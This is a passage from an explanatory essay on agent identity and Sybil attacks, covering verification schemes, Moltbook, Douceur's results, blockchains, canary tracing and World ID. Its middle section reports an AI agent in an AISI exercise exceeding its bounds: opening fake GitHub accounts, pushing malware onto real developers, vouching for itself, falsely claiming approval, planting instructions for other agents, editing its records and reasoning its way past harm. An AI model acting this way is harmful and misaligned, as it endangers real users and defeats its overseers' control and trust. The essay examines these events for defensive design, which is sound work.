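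BAID also doesn't prove that the language model computed its answer correctly. The model can run on an outside service, and the agent proves only that the answer came from that service over an encrypted connection. The two ends of an ordinary encrypted web connection share the same keys, so the agent's operator could in principle forge an answer from the service. Some designs prevent this by giving a third party part of the key. Even if the answer is genuine, the proof would show only that the agent faithfully processed what it read, which could include a malicious instruction on a web page.

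Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured its blockchain costs in *gas*, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation:

| Operation | Gas |
|---|---|
| Register a user | 390,325 |
| Register an agent | 507,763 |
| Update an agent | 128,837 |
| Remove an agent | 124,117 |

Registering an agent would cost about 0.0005 ether at a gas price of one billionth of an ether per unit. Checking a proof reportedly takes milliseconds. The blockchain figures come from a test network and concern cost, so they don't show how well BAID would resist a determined attacker. An owner can register several agents, although each one is linked to the same verified person.

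### ABCD: adding behaviour to the fingerprint

The ABCD framework, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposed in October 2026, leaves trusted hardware out so that it can work on any machine. Its name comes from four layers:

- **Algorithmic fingerprint:** a hash of the model, with a record of where it came from.
- **Behavioural fingerprint:** measurements of how the agent performs over time.
- **Cryptographic identity:** a key and an identifier for each agent, with the challenge and response described earlier.
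- **Delegation:** a time-limited authorisation that ties the agent's actions to a human, with collateral committed in advance.

Without special hardware or a proof of computation, an operator can easily register the hash of a well-behaved model and run a different one. The behavioural layer is meant to catch this by comparing the agent's performance with what the registered model should do. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves theorems about detecting such swaps, resisting impersonation and enforcing time limits. It also works through a scenario in which one agent impersonates another.

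Behavioural checks should catch an operator who substitutes a cheaper, worse model, but they are much less likely to catch a model altered to misbehave only rarely. If the altered model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, then 1,000 random test requests will miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. A capable agent might also recognise the tests and behave well during them.

The paper is more realistic about copying than many identity proposals because it assumes that an attacker can copy models and register valid identifiers at almost no cost. Copies of one model share the first fingerprint and probably much of the second, so keys are needed to tell them apart. The delegation layer is needed to show that forty of them belong to one person, and it can do that only if the person hasn't registered under several names.

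## The AISI incident, in which an agent invented reviewers

In AISI's July 2026 exercise, an agent registered under several names on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and discuss one another's changes. No one had asked it to do this. The agent proposed malicious code from one account, then used a second to vouch for the code as if an independent programmer had checked it.

### The exercise

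AISI was comparing a new *cyber range*, a simulated network where agents try to break into computers, with one already in use. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models.

AISI had let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters, or *cyber classifiers*, to measure the models' full capabilities. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the agents were not explicitly told what they were forbidden to do online.

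In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its model Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went beyond the exercise | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

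That is about one Mythos 5 run in five, but the runs were not independent trials. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others on the same challenge to work with it, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used these, much as the ExploitGym agents built on what others had left on their message board, so the first agent's behaviour may have raised the count in later runs. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single agent's long campaign to get its code accepted.

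### The second account

That agent had failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), it noticed that a machine in the range was contacting GitHub and searched the site for a project that the machine might download software from. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that someone in charge of the project has to accept, and presented it as a fix for a crash.

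The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes AISI's diagram of the whole episode, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent files. It also posted a message that looked like the output of an automated tool, for the next AI agent to read. Although nobody had approved the pull request, the agent wrote in this message that it had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it into the project.

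An outsider then examined the code and warned that the change contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied his claim from its first account and planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second, so that the support would look independent. It then wrote from the second account that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and used the first to thank the second for "the independent verification".

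SecurityBrief UK orders the events slightly differently, with the second account appearing after the maintainer first declined the change and the emails coming later. It adds that after another refusal, the agent called the malicious code an accident, made superficial changes and submitted it again. AISI also found that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

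### What stopped it

The maintainer never accepted the change. Meanwhile, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code had opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. If they had used an ordinary computer, the agent might have had access to that instead.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a testing system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting outside the exercise since 25 July. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on vigilant people rather than a technical barrier.

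Red Sky Alliance gives some of the credit to GitHub, which does not run automated checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. It argues that the maintainer had a chance to catch the code only because of this delay. That seems too strong. Delaying the checks is sensible because they run a contributor's code on a test machine, but passing them does not normally put the code into the project, so someone still had to accept it.

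Demir had no more formal say in the project than the agent's second account did, and both may have been strangers to the maintainer. But the maintainer could check Demir's warning by looking for the malware, while the second account gave only an unsupported assurance that there was none. Believing a false endorsement is also more harmful than believing a false warning, because it could infect everyone who installs the software rather than waste an afternoon. A project can therefore consider warnings from anyone and still give no weight to a stranger's endorsement.

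### Did the agent know the people were real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the people, whom it had called "personas", were part of the test. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's attempt to find out.

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The researchers compacted the run at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator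 supplying every response so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack.

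A lack of information does not explain the behaviour well. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, but from evidence that could not settle the question. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument like this one. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

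Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning* and think it probably comes from a drive to complete the task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because it comes from the model's own reasoning and answers and they lack information about its training. If they are right, such reasoning could also mislead monitors. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified.

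Faulty task instructions were also partly to blame. In some runs, they ruled out the intended route, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

To see how widespread the problem was, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

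| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The low rates for Anthropic's later models are encouraging but have a similar weakness. Those models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently when it sees no sign of one.

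### Responses

Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on how to evaluate capable agents safely. Constantin reports that by October the company was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and added real-time monitoring of evaluations.

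AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day, after sharing findings with each other. Because AISI had run the exercise and Anthropic had built the model, an outside review would be valuable. In its October report, AISI said it was giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

GitHub confirmed that the fake accounts, which are now gone, had broken its terms of service, according to Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack*. GitHub also worked with AISI to clean up what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

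GitHub's terms have long allowed each person one free account, plus one for automated tasks, and have prohibited accounts registered by bots. The agent had accounts anyway, and AISI reported them to GitHub only after it had stopped the runs. Rules that GitHub may enforce only later do little to help a maintainer judge a review.

Obstacles at sign-up are more effective because they take effect before the agent sends its first message. When Mythos 5 failed to deliver malicious code in the simulated challenges, it gave mainly practical reasons. In one run, it could get neither an email account nor a GitHub account. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also cited mainly practical barriers, whereas the other five models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. The researchers infer that the models held back by practical barriers might attack more often where accounts are easier to get.

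### Who gets a vote

The second account's review could only influence the maintainer by persuasion. Reading someone else's code carefully takes time, and many maintainers are volunteers, so they welcome a report from another programmer who has already read it. This review was worthless, an epistemic Sybil in Bara's sense, because the agent would have posted a favourable review whatever the code did.

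A project can avoid having to judge such reviews by deciding in advance whose approval counts. Let *L* be the list of people allowed to approve changes, *A* the set of accounts that have approved a particular change, and *a* its author. The project accepts the change only if

|(*A* ∖ {*a*}) ∩ *L*| ≥ *k*,

where *k* is the number of approvals it requires. In words, at least *k* people on the list, other than the author, must have approved. An agent that opens a thousand accounts makes *A* larger but leaves *L* alone, so the count stays where it was. If the project counted approvals from everyone, the agent would need only *k* extra accounts.

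This defence works well against a capable agent because nobody has to detect a fake. Fluent writing and a plausible history don't help an account that isn't on the list. The rule also works when we don't know how many of the outside accounts are human.

GitHub has supported rules like this for years. A project can protect the main version of its code and require a set number of approving reviews before anyone merges a change. Anyone can post a review on a public project, but only reviews from people with *write access*, meaning permission to change the project, count towards that number. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. The project can also name *code owners* who must approve changes to particular files, and it can cancel earlier approvals when the author changes the code. Without this last setting, someone could get approval for a harmless version and then replace it with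 a harmful one.

The same record would protect against the false bot message. To check whether a change has approval, an agent should get the list of approving reviews from GitHub and compare it with the project's rule, rather than rely on a comment that claims approval. The harness can make this check in ordinary code, as it can for approvals a user gives by pressing a button.

But the agent's second account never had a vote for this rule to take away. Even without a review rule, only someone with write access can merge a pull request. The agent was trying to influence the person who did have a vote, and the list does not prevent that.

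### What the list leaves exposed

Requiring a second listed reviewer helps if one maintainer gives in. Suppose each reviewer misses a malicious change one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one time in ten if the second reviewer trusts the first. The AISI agent emailed both maintainers, so it could have misled them with the same story. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading the code before they read the discussion. In a project with only one active maintainer, requiring a second approval would stop work whenever nobody else was available.

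Filling the gap with an AI reviewer would be risky here, because the AISI agent also wrote hidden instructions aimed at coding agents that might read the project's pages. If one of those agents had been on the list of reviewers, a successful prompt injection could have produced a valid approval. A safer arrangement lets an AI reviewer raise objections and block a change, but doesn't count its approval.

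The other weak point is the listed person's account. GitHub records that the maintainer's account approved a change, but not who was using the account. Some of the files the AISI agent sent were meant to get maintainers, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. If that had worked, the agent might have acted through a maintainer's login, and under the rule, its approval would have counted as genuine.

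A maintainer's own coding agent can cause the same problem without an attacker. If it uses the maintainer's credentials, it can approve a change under the maintainer's name, much as the agent in the first forum example posted from the programmer's account. The maintainer can prevent this by giving the agent a separate account that can propose changes but has no write access. Especially important projects could also require confirmation of each merge through a separate channel.

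Project administrators can get around the rule because they control the list and can change the settings. On GitHub, they can also often bypass the rule unless the project applies it to administrators too. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may therefore not need to fool any reviewer.

A patient attacker can also try to join the list. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing to xz, a widely used compression tool. Other accounts, which many investigators believe were part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and later added a *backdoor*, hidden code that could give an attacker access to other people's machines. An engineer found it in March 2024 while investigating why some logins took half a second longer.

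## Moltbook and the cost of an identity

A website that anyone can join can't list the few people whose approval counts, as a software project can, so its defense against fabricated agents depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account. On Moltbook in early 2026, getting one was very easy.

Moltbook is a discussion forum, much like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within days it had 1.5 million registered agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that anyone on the internet could read and edit the site's database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, roughly one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how quickly anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or a person running a script.

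The average of 88 accounts per owner is misleading, partly because Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). He told Fortune (2026) that this could be done in minutes. If Wiz's total includes those accounts, the remaining half-million come to about 29 per owner. Many accounts were also inactive. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found only about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts.

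The database also held an access token for every agent. Anyone with these tokens could post and send messages as the agents they belonged to, including the popular agents that others were most likely to read. An attacker who wanted to control many agents could therefore register new ones for free or take over existing ones, and charging for new accounts would have prevented only the first. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker can also persuade other people's agents. In a study they cite, a few agents controlled by an attacker argued so confidently in a debate that the others came to accept the attacker's conclusion.

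Moltbook fixed the database a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every token. But new accounts were still easy to get, and two days after the site reopened, four accounts flooded it with comments. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced 131,399 comments to them, about a third of the total at that point. Nearly all of those with a readable timestamp were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one script working through a list. Li counts it as evidence against a single operator that the accounts' comments varied more than most agents' did. This seems weak evidence, since a language model can easily vary its wording.

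*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for shared control more widely and found at least one sign of it in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. The signs were identical posts, similar timing, numbered names and replies to one's own posts. Some have innocent explanations. For example, 136 agents posted the same line of code to create a cryptocurrency token, but separate owners could have copied it from each other. The method also misses careful operators, because one agent posing as many can vary its names, wording and timing.

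Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In MediaPost's *Meta Moltbook Acquisition Teases Fully Automated Future*, Meta's head of AI product describes a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Within days, new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today, and agents needed a human's verification to renew their access. In June the site listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000, or 7%, were human-verified. That label shows that an agent has a human owner, but not how many other agents the same person has.

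### Douceur's model

Moltbook could set conditions for joining because one company ran it. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur asked what participants can do when nobody has that power. In its model, computers share a channel that delivers every message to all of them within a known time. Honest computers follow the rules and present one identity each, while a dishonest computer can do anything its resources allow, including presenting several. An identity can be as simple as a hash of a public key, so nobody can forge someone else's.

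One honest computer, the checker, has to decide which identities to accept. It has no private line to any other machine, because such a line would already show that a separate machine was at the other end.

These conditions are easier for defenders than those on the real internet, where messages get lost and attackers can block them. This strengthens Douceur's negative results, because an attack that succeeds here should also succeed under real conditions.

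Without an authority to ask, the checker can test newcomers itself or rely on identities it has already accepted. If it tests them itself, it needs a task that two computers can do but one can't. Douceur suggests limits on communication, storage or computation. For computation, the checker sends each identity a random value *y* and asks for values *x* and *z* such that

hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* zero bits,

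where the bars mean that the values are joined together. The only known way to solve this is to keep trying values. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, and 20 zeros take about a million tries, but the checker needs only one hash to verify the answer.

### What the tests cannot do

Douceur's first result concerns fast machines. Let *r*_M be the resources of the weakest computer that the system wants to admit, and *r*_f those of a dishonest one. The dishonest computer can then present

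*g* = ⌊*r*_f / *r*_M⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. The test must be easy enough for the weakest computer to pass, so a computer with five times the resources can pass it five times at once.

Suppose nine honest people have ordinary laptops and a tenth, dishonest participant has a machine five times as fast. The checker receives 14 identities, five of them dishonest. By the Byzantine generals formula, 14 participants can tolerate at most four traitors, so one machine in ten is enough to break the guarantee. A machine ten times as fast would have ten votes against the honest participants' nine and win any majority vote.

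Admitting weaker computers makes this worse. If one of the nine honest people has only a phone that is a fifth as fast as a laptop, the puzzle has to become five times easier. The dishonest machine that had five identities now has 25, while the honest participants still have nine between them.

The second result is that the checker must test everyone at the same time. If a laptop needs a minute to solve the puzzle and the checker tests newcomers one at a time, the laptop can collect 60 identities in an hour and keep going. Storage tests can partly avoid this problem, because the checker can make each identity hold a large file and keep asking for pieces of it. But an honest participant then has to give up most of its disk for as long as it stays.

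Relying on accepted identities to vouch for newcomers brings further problems. If the checker accepts any newcomer that three accepted identities vouch for, the machine with five times the resources can pass the test three times, then use those identities to vouch for as many invented ones as it likes. Three ordinary dishonest machines working together could do the same.

Even one ordinary laptop can acquire several identities if the honest computers test newcomers at different times. If there are twelve honest computers and three must vouch for each newcomer, the laptop can divide them into four groups of three and take each group's test in turn under a different name. Each name then has three vouchers, so the checker accepts all four. If every dishonest participant does this, a system that can tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only a twelfth of its participants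 being dishonest.

Douceur concludes that resource tests would work only if everyone had nearly equal resources and were all tested at once, and that neither is realistic in a large system. The remaining option is to rely on an authority, sometimes without the designers noticing. One storage system of the time identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisations that hand out addresses. A website that asks for a phone number likewise depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

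Bazzi and Konjevod later argued that a system can test a group of identities as a whole, without proving that any two particular ones are distinct. This could be enough for a vote, where the organiser mainly wants to know that the majority isn't all one party. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the 90 papers it sorted either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution.

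### CAPTCHAs

Another approach accepts that people can have several identities but requires some money or effort for each one. A CAPTCHA takes a few seconds of human attention. Businesses pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs and sell the solutions in bulk for a dollar or two per thousand, so CAPTCHAs have never made accounts truly scarce, but they did make it a nuisance to create large numbers of them.

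AI has been lowering that price. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of puzzle, and all of them fell well short of the 93.3% that people scored. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight models ten types of puzzle to solve by clicking and dragging in a simulated browser. Here are five of the eight, with success rates in per cent:

| Model | Distorted text | Icons in order | Restoring tiles | Average of all ten types |
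|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 97 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 28 | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 25 | 37 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen-Max | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

These results come from uncluttered pages where only the final answer counted. The agents did worse on busier pages, and worse still when the test also checked how they moved and clicked. Real sites use other signals, such as a visitor's network address, that the benchmark doesn't reproduce.

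Still, these models are several releases old, and a spammer doesn't need a perfect score. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time solves a puzzle after about four tries on average, so a site that allows unlimited retries only slightly delays it in getting an account. A site could use only the puzzles that agents fail, but it would have to keep replacing them, and hard puzzles also turn away people.

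Obstacles at sign-up can still stop an agent that lacks the right tools, as they did in one of the simulated runs of Mythos 5. They are useful for now, but a poor long-term safeguard because agents are improving.

In February, Moltbook began asking anyone who posted to solve a maths problem about lobsters, to check that they were an AI agent and not a human. The problem is written in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. But a human can pass by giving the problem to a model, and an operator with a thousand fake agents can have one model answer for all of them.

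### Why Bitcoin counts computing power

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, has no company that decides who may take part. Its users must agree on a single history of payments, or someone could spend the same coin twice. Satoshi Nakamoto, its unknown designer or designers, considered giving each internet address a vote but rejected the idea because anyone who obtained many addresses could outvote everyone else. Bitcoin instead bases influence on computing power, a method called *proof of work*.

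Computers called *miners* gather recent payments into a block, together with the hash of the previous block. Each miner then looks for a number *N* such that

hash(block, *N*) < *T*,

where *T* is a target that the whole network uses. This is much like Douceur's puzzle. The first miner to find a solution publishes the block and earns some coins, and everyone else checks the answer and starts on the next block. The software adjusts *T* about every two weeks so that a block takes roughly ten minutes. If there are two competing histories, participants follow the one that took more work to produce.

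A miner with computing power *h*, out of a total *H*, finds the next block with probability *h*/*H*. If it splits itself into *k* accounts, each has a chance of *h*/(*kH*), and together they still have *h*/*H*. Compare this with a vote among ten people who own identical computers, one of whom is dishonest:

| Accounts the dishonest person opens | Share of the vote if accounts count | Share if computing power counts |
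|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

Douceur's first result still applies to Bitcoin. A miner with five times the computing power has five times the influence, but Bitcoin isn't designed to count people. It deals with the second result by repeating the test indefinitely. Each puzzle includes the previous block, so miners can't reuse old work or get far ahead, and they have to keep paying for electricity to keep their influence.

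The design assumes that honest miners have more than half of the computing power. Suppose a dishonest miner has a share *q*, the honest ones have *p* = 1 − *q*, and the dishonest miner wants to erase a payment by building a different history from *z* blocks behind. If *q* is less than *p*, its chance of ever catching up is

(*q*/*p*)^*z*.

A miner with 10% of the power and six blocks to make up has about a two in a million chance of catching up. With 30%, the chance is about 0.6%. With half or more, the miner will eventually succeed. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed in 2013 that even when honest miners hold a majority of the power, a miner with more than a third can still cheat, earning more than its share by keeping some blocks secret for a while.

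### Proof of stake

Ethereum, another blockchain, switched in 2022 to *proof of stake*, where influence depends on how much money participants lock up. Participants run *validators*, each backed by a deposit of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The software picks validators at random to propose blocks, with odds proportional to their deposits, and weights the other validators' votes the same way. A person who deposits 320 ether has the same total weight with one validator as with ten.

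A block becomes final after validators with at least two-thirds of the total stake vote for it. If two contradictory blocks both became final, validators with at least a third of the stake would have to have voted for both, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Voting for both breaks the rules, and the validators' signatures would prove they had done it, so the software could take their deposits. Signatures also expose a lying commander in the signed version of the generals' problem, but validators lose money as well.

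This is an advantage over proof of work, where an attacker still owns the machines after a failed attack. But the software can penalise only violations it can verify automatically, such as two contradictory votes. If an agent put down a deposit and then told a maintainer that malicious code was safe, somebody would have to examine the code and decide whether the agent should lose the money.

### How much a price protects

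Suppose each identity costs *c*, there are *n* honest voters, and an attacker would gain *G* by winning a majority vote. The attacker needs *n* + 1 identities, so the attack loses money only if

(*n* + 1)*c* > *G*.

If an attacker would gain $10,000 by outvoting 100,000 honest voters, a fee of ten cents per identity is just enough to make the attack unprofitable. If a software project has only three honest reviewers, the fee would have to exceed $2,500, which would also drive away most honest reviewers. Fees therefore protect large crowds much better than small groups, and a small project is better off with a list of approved reviewers.

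A large site can also have many votes with few voters. On Moltbook, the four accounts that Li identified targeted almost entirely posts with fewer than ten upvotes. An attacker with ten accounts at ten cents each could outvote the honest voters on such a post for a dollar, then reuse the accounts on the next post. Charging for each vote would fix this, but honest participants would also have to pay every time they voted.

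An advantage of pricing over most of the defences so far is that it doesn't depend on participants telling the truth about themselves. An agent can lie about its name, its owner and its software, but a thousand accounts still cost it a thousand times as much as one. Bitcoin and Ethereum do rely on honest participants controlling most of the computing power or money, but those participants don't have to be identified.

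The drawback of charging for identities is that influence goes to whoever can pay. Ten dollars matters much more to a student in a poor country than to a company. Agents make the problem worse because their operators may give them budgets, and an agent that earns money can keep buying identities. An agent with stolen cards or access to other people's computers can get them at someone else's expense. Pricing would probably have stopped Nagli's million accounts, but it would have done little against the second GitHub account in the AISI incident, because the agent needed only one extra account.

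Some systems therefore require things that are harder to buy quickly, such as a credential limited to one per human, friendships with real people or a history of good ratings.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Prices would also matter more if people could find out who was behind an agent that misbehaved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to do this for agents that run on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A scam victim, for example, can see what the agent does but not whose it is. The company can see which customer account is using its model, but not what the agent is doing in the outside world.

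When agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own tests. Nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations met. Chocron and colleagues want a faster way to connect such records:

1. An authority, such as the police or a website's abuse team, secretly chooses some distinctive signals, called *canaries*, and puts them where the agent will read them.
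2. It notes roughly when the agent read them.
3. It sends the canaries and that short period of time to the model company.
4. The company searches its logs for sessions that contain enough of the canaries and finds the account behind them.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as an invented reference number in a reply to the agent. In the researchers' tests on real agents, detection was nearly perfect when the operator wasn't trying to hide. But an operator could remove the string by having software rewrite every message before the model sees it.

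For that case they use *semantic* canaries, which are part of the meaning. In a phone call, the canary might be a particular combination of topic and tone. If the operator's software removes those, the agent can't respond to what the caller is saying, so it can't carry on the scam. A single feature would match many innocent sessions, but a combination is much rarer. If four independent features each appear by chance in one session in 20, all four appear together in one session in 160,000. Chocron and colleagues found that these canaries survived attempts to disguise them and that companies could search their logs quickly enough for practical use.

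The method works without the agent's cooperation, and the agent doesn't have to reveal its owner to every site it visits. But the method relies on the company to keep logs and answer requests honestly, and it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. A match shows only which session read the canary, so an authority that puts a canary on a public page may find the accounts of harmless agents that visited the page.

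Tracing could also help against Sybil attacks. If an investigator gave a different canary to each of forty suspicious reviewers and the company found all forty canaries in one customer's logs, that would be strong evidence that one operator ran all the reviewers. The operator could respond by opening forty accounts with the company, perhaps under false names, but each account would still need a payment method, which Moltbook did not require.

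*CAPTA* (2026) identifies which model drives an agent by giving the agent questions disguised as a CAPTCHA and comparing its preferences with those of known models. This can't show who sent the agent, because thousands of customers may use the same model. A retrained model may also look like a different one. The researchers also packaged a weather service as an add-on that included a notice that agents might have to pass a check. All 28 combinations of agent and model they tried completed the check without asking their users, and none raised a security warning.

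## World ID and proof of personhood

To limit how many agents each person has, a site like Moltbook needs a way to count people. *Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human, without necessarily revealing which one. The best-known system for providing it is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, co-founded.

### Enrolling an eye

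To enrol, a person looks into an *Orb*, a purpose-built camera that checks for a live human and photographs both eyes. It turns each iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, into an *iris code* of 12,800 bits. Dock's *Inside World ID*, a summary of a talk about the system, says the designers chose irises because they contain a lot of detail and, unlike fingerprints, don't leave traces everywhere.

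World then has to check whether the person has enrolled before. Two photographs of one eye rarely produce exactly the same code, so the system looks for a close match. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, a paper co-written by Worldcoin Foundation staff, explain the method. Each code comes with a mask showing which bits to ignore, for instance because an eyelash was in the way. Using only the bits that are visible in both codes, the system calculates

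*d* = (visible bits that differ) / (all visible bits).

Codes from different eyes differ in roughly half their bits, much as two series of coin tosses would. If the fraction of differing bits, *d*, is below a set threshold, the system treats the eye as already enrolled and refuses the enrolment. For each eye, it compares 31 slightly rotated versions of the new code with the stored codes.

A central database of iris codes would attract attackers, so Bloemen and colleagues split each stored value into three random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 65,536. For example, the value 1 can be split into 20,000, 40,000 and 5,537, which add up to 65,537, and subtracting 65,536 gives 1. Three parties each hold only some of these numbers, and together they can check whether a new code matches a stored one without any of them seeing a whole code. With eight high-end AI processors each, the parties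 made 4.29 billion comparisons per second.

The codes stay secret only if no two of the three parties collude. The basic version also assumes that all three follow the procedure, though according to the paper, the method can be adapted to handle parties that cheat.

### One code per service

In World ID's original design, the user's phone creates a random secret *s* and publishes a *commitment*, a value calculated from *s* that doesn't reveal it. World keeps a public list of the commitments of everyone who has passed the iris check.

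Suppose Maria joins a forum that allows one account per person. Her phone calculates

*n* = hash(*s*, forum, "register")

and sends *n*, called a *nullifier*, to the forum. With it goes a zero-knowledge proof that the secret behind *n* belongs to some commitment on the list. The forum doesn't learn *s* or which commitment is Maria's.

If Maria tries to register again, the same inputs give the same *n*, so the forum can match it to the existing account. She can't make up a different code, because the proof would fail. For a valid one, she would need a second secret on the list, which would mean enrolling again with the same eyes.

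Suppose Maria also signs a petition on another site. Her code there is different because the site's name is different, and the two codes look like unrelated random numbers. The sites would have to guess her secret to test whether both codes came from the same person, and it has far too many possible values to guess.

World ID's published software (*world-id-primitives 0.8.0*) derives each code from the user, the service and the action, so a user's code changes when the action does. If the forum renamed its action "register-2", every member would get a new code and could open another account. Sites can also change the action deliberately, for example by including the date in it to allow one free download per day. A separate *session identifier* lets a site recognise a returning user.

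World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, lets users replace a lost or stolen key. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes this as a move from credentials on a single device to accounts with recovery. If codes still came from the user's key, Maria could replace her key and register with the forum again. World ID's *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* instead calculates the code from her account's position in a registry, which stays the same when the key changes. Anyone could try every position, so the calculation also needs secret keys held by a group of servers. Maria's phone disguises its request so that the servers can do their part without learning which account is hers.

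All this protects only the codes. If Maria gives both sites the same email address, they can still link her accounts.

### Two requirements for a credential

World ID is one example of a broader idea that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out. They give two requirements:

- **Credential limits:** an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and takes steps to limit the harm from theft or transfer.
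- **Unlinkable pseudonymity:** services can't link a person's activity through the credential, even if they collude with each other and the issuer.

An issuer can offer credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. A government, for instance, could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The approach relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

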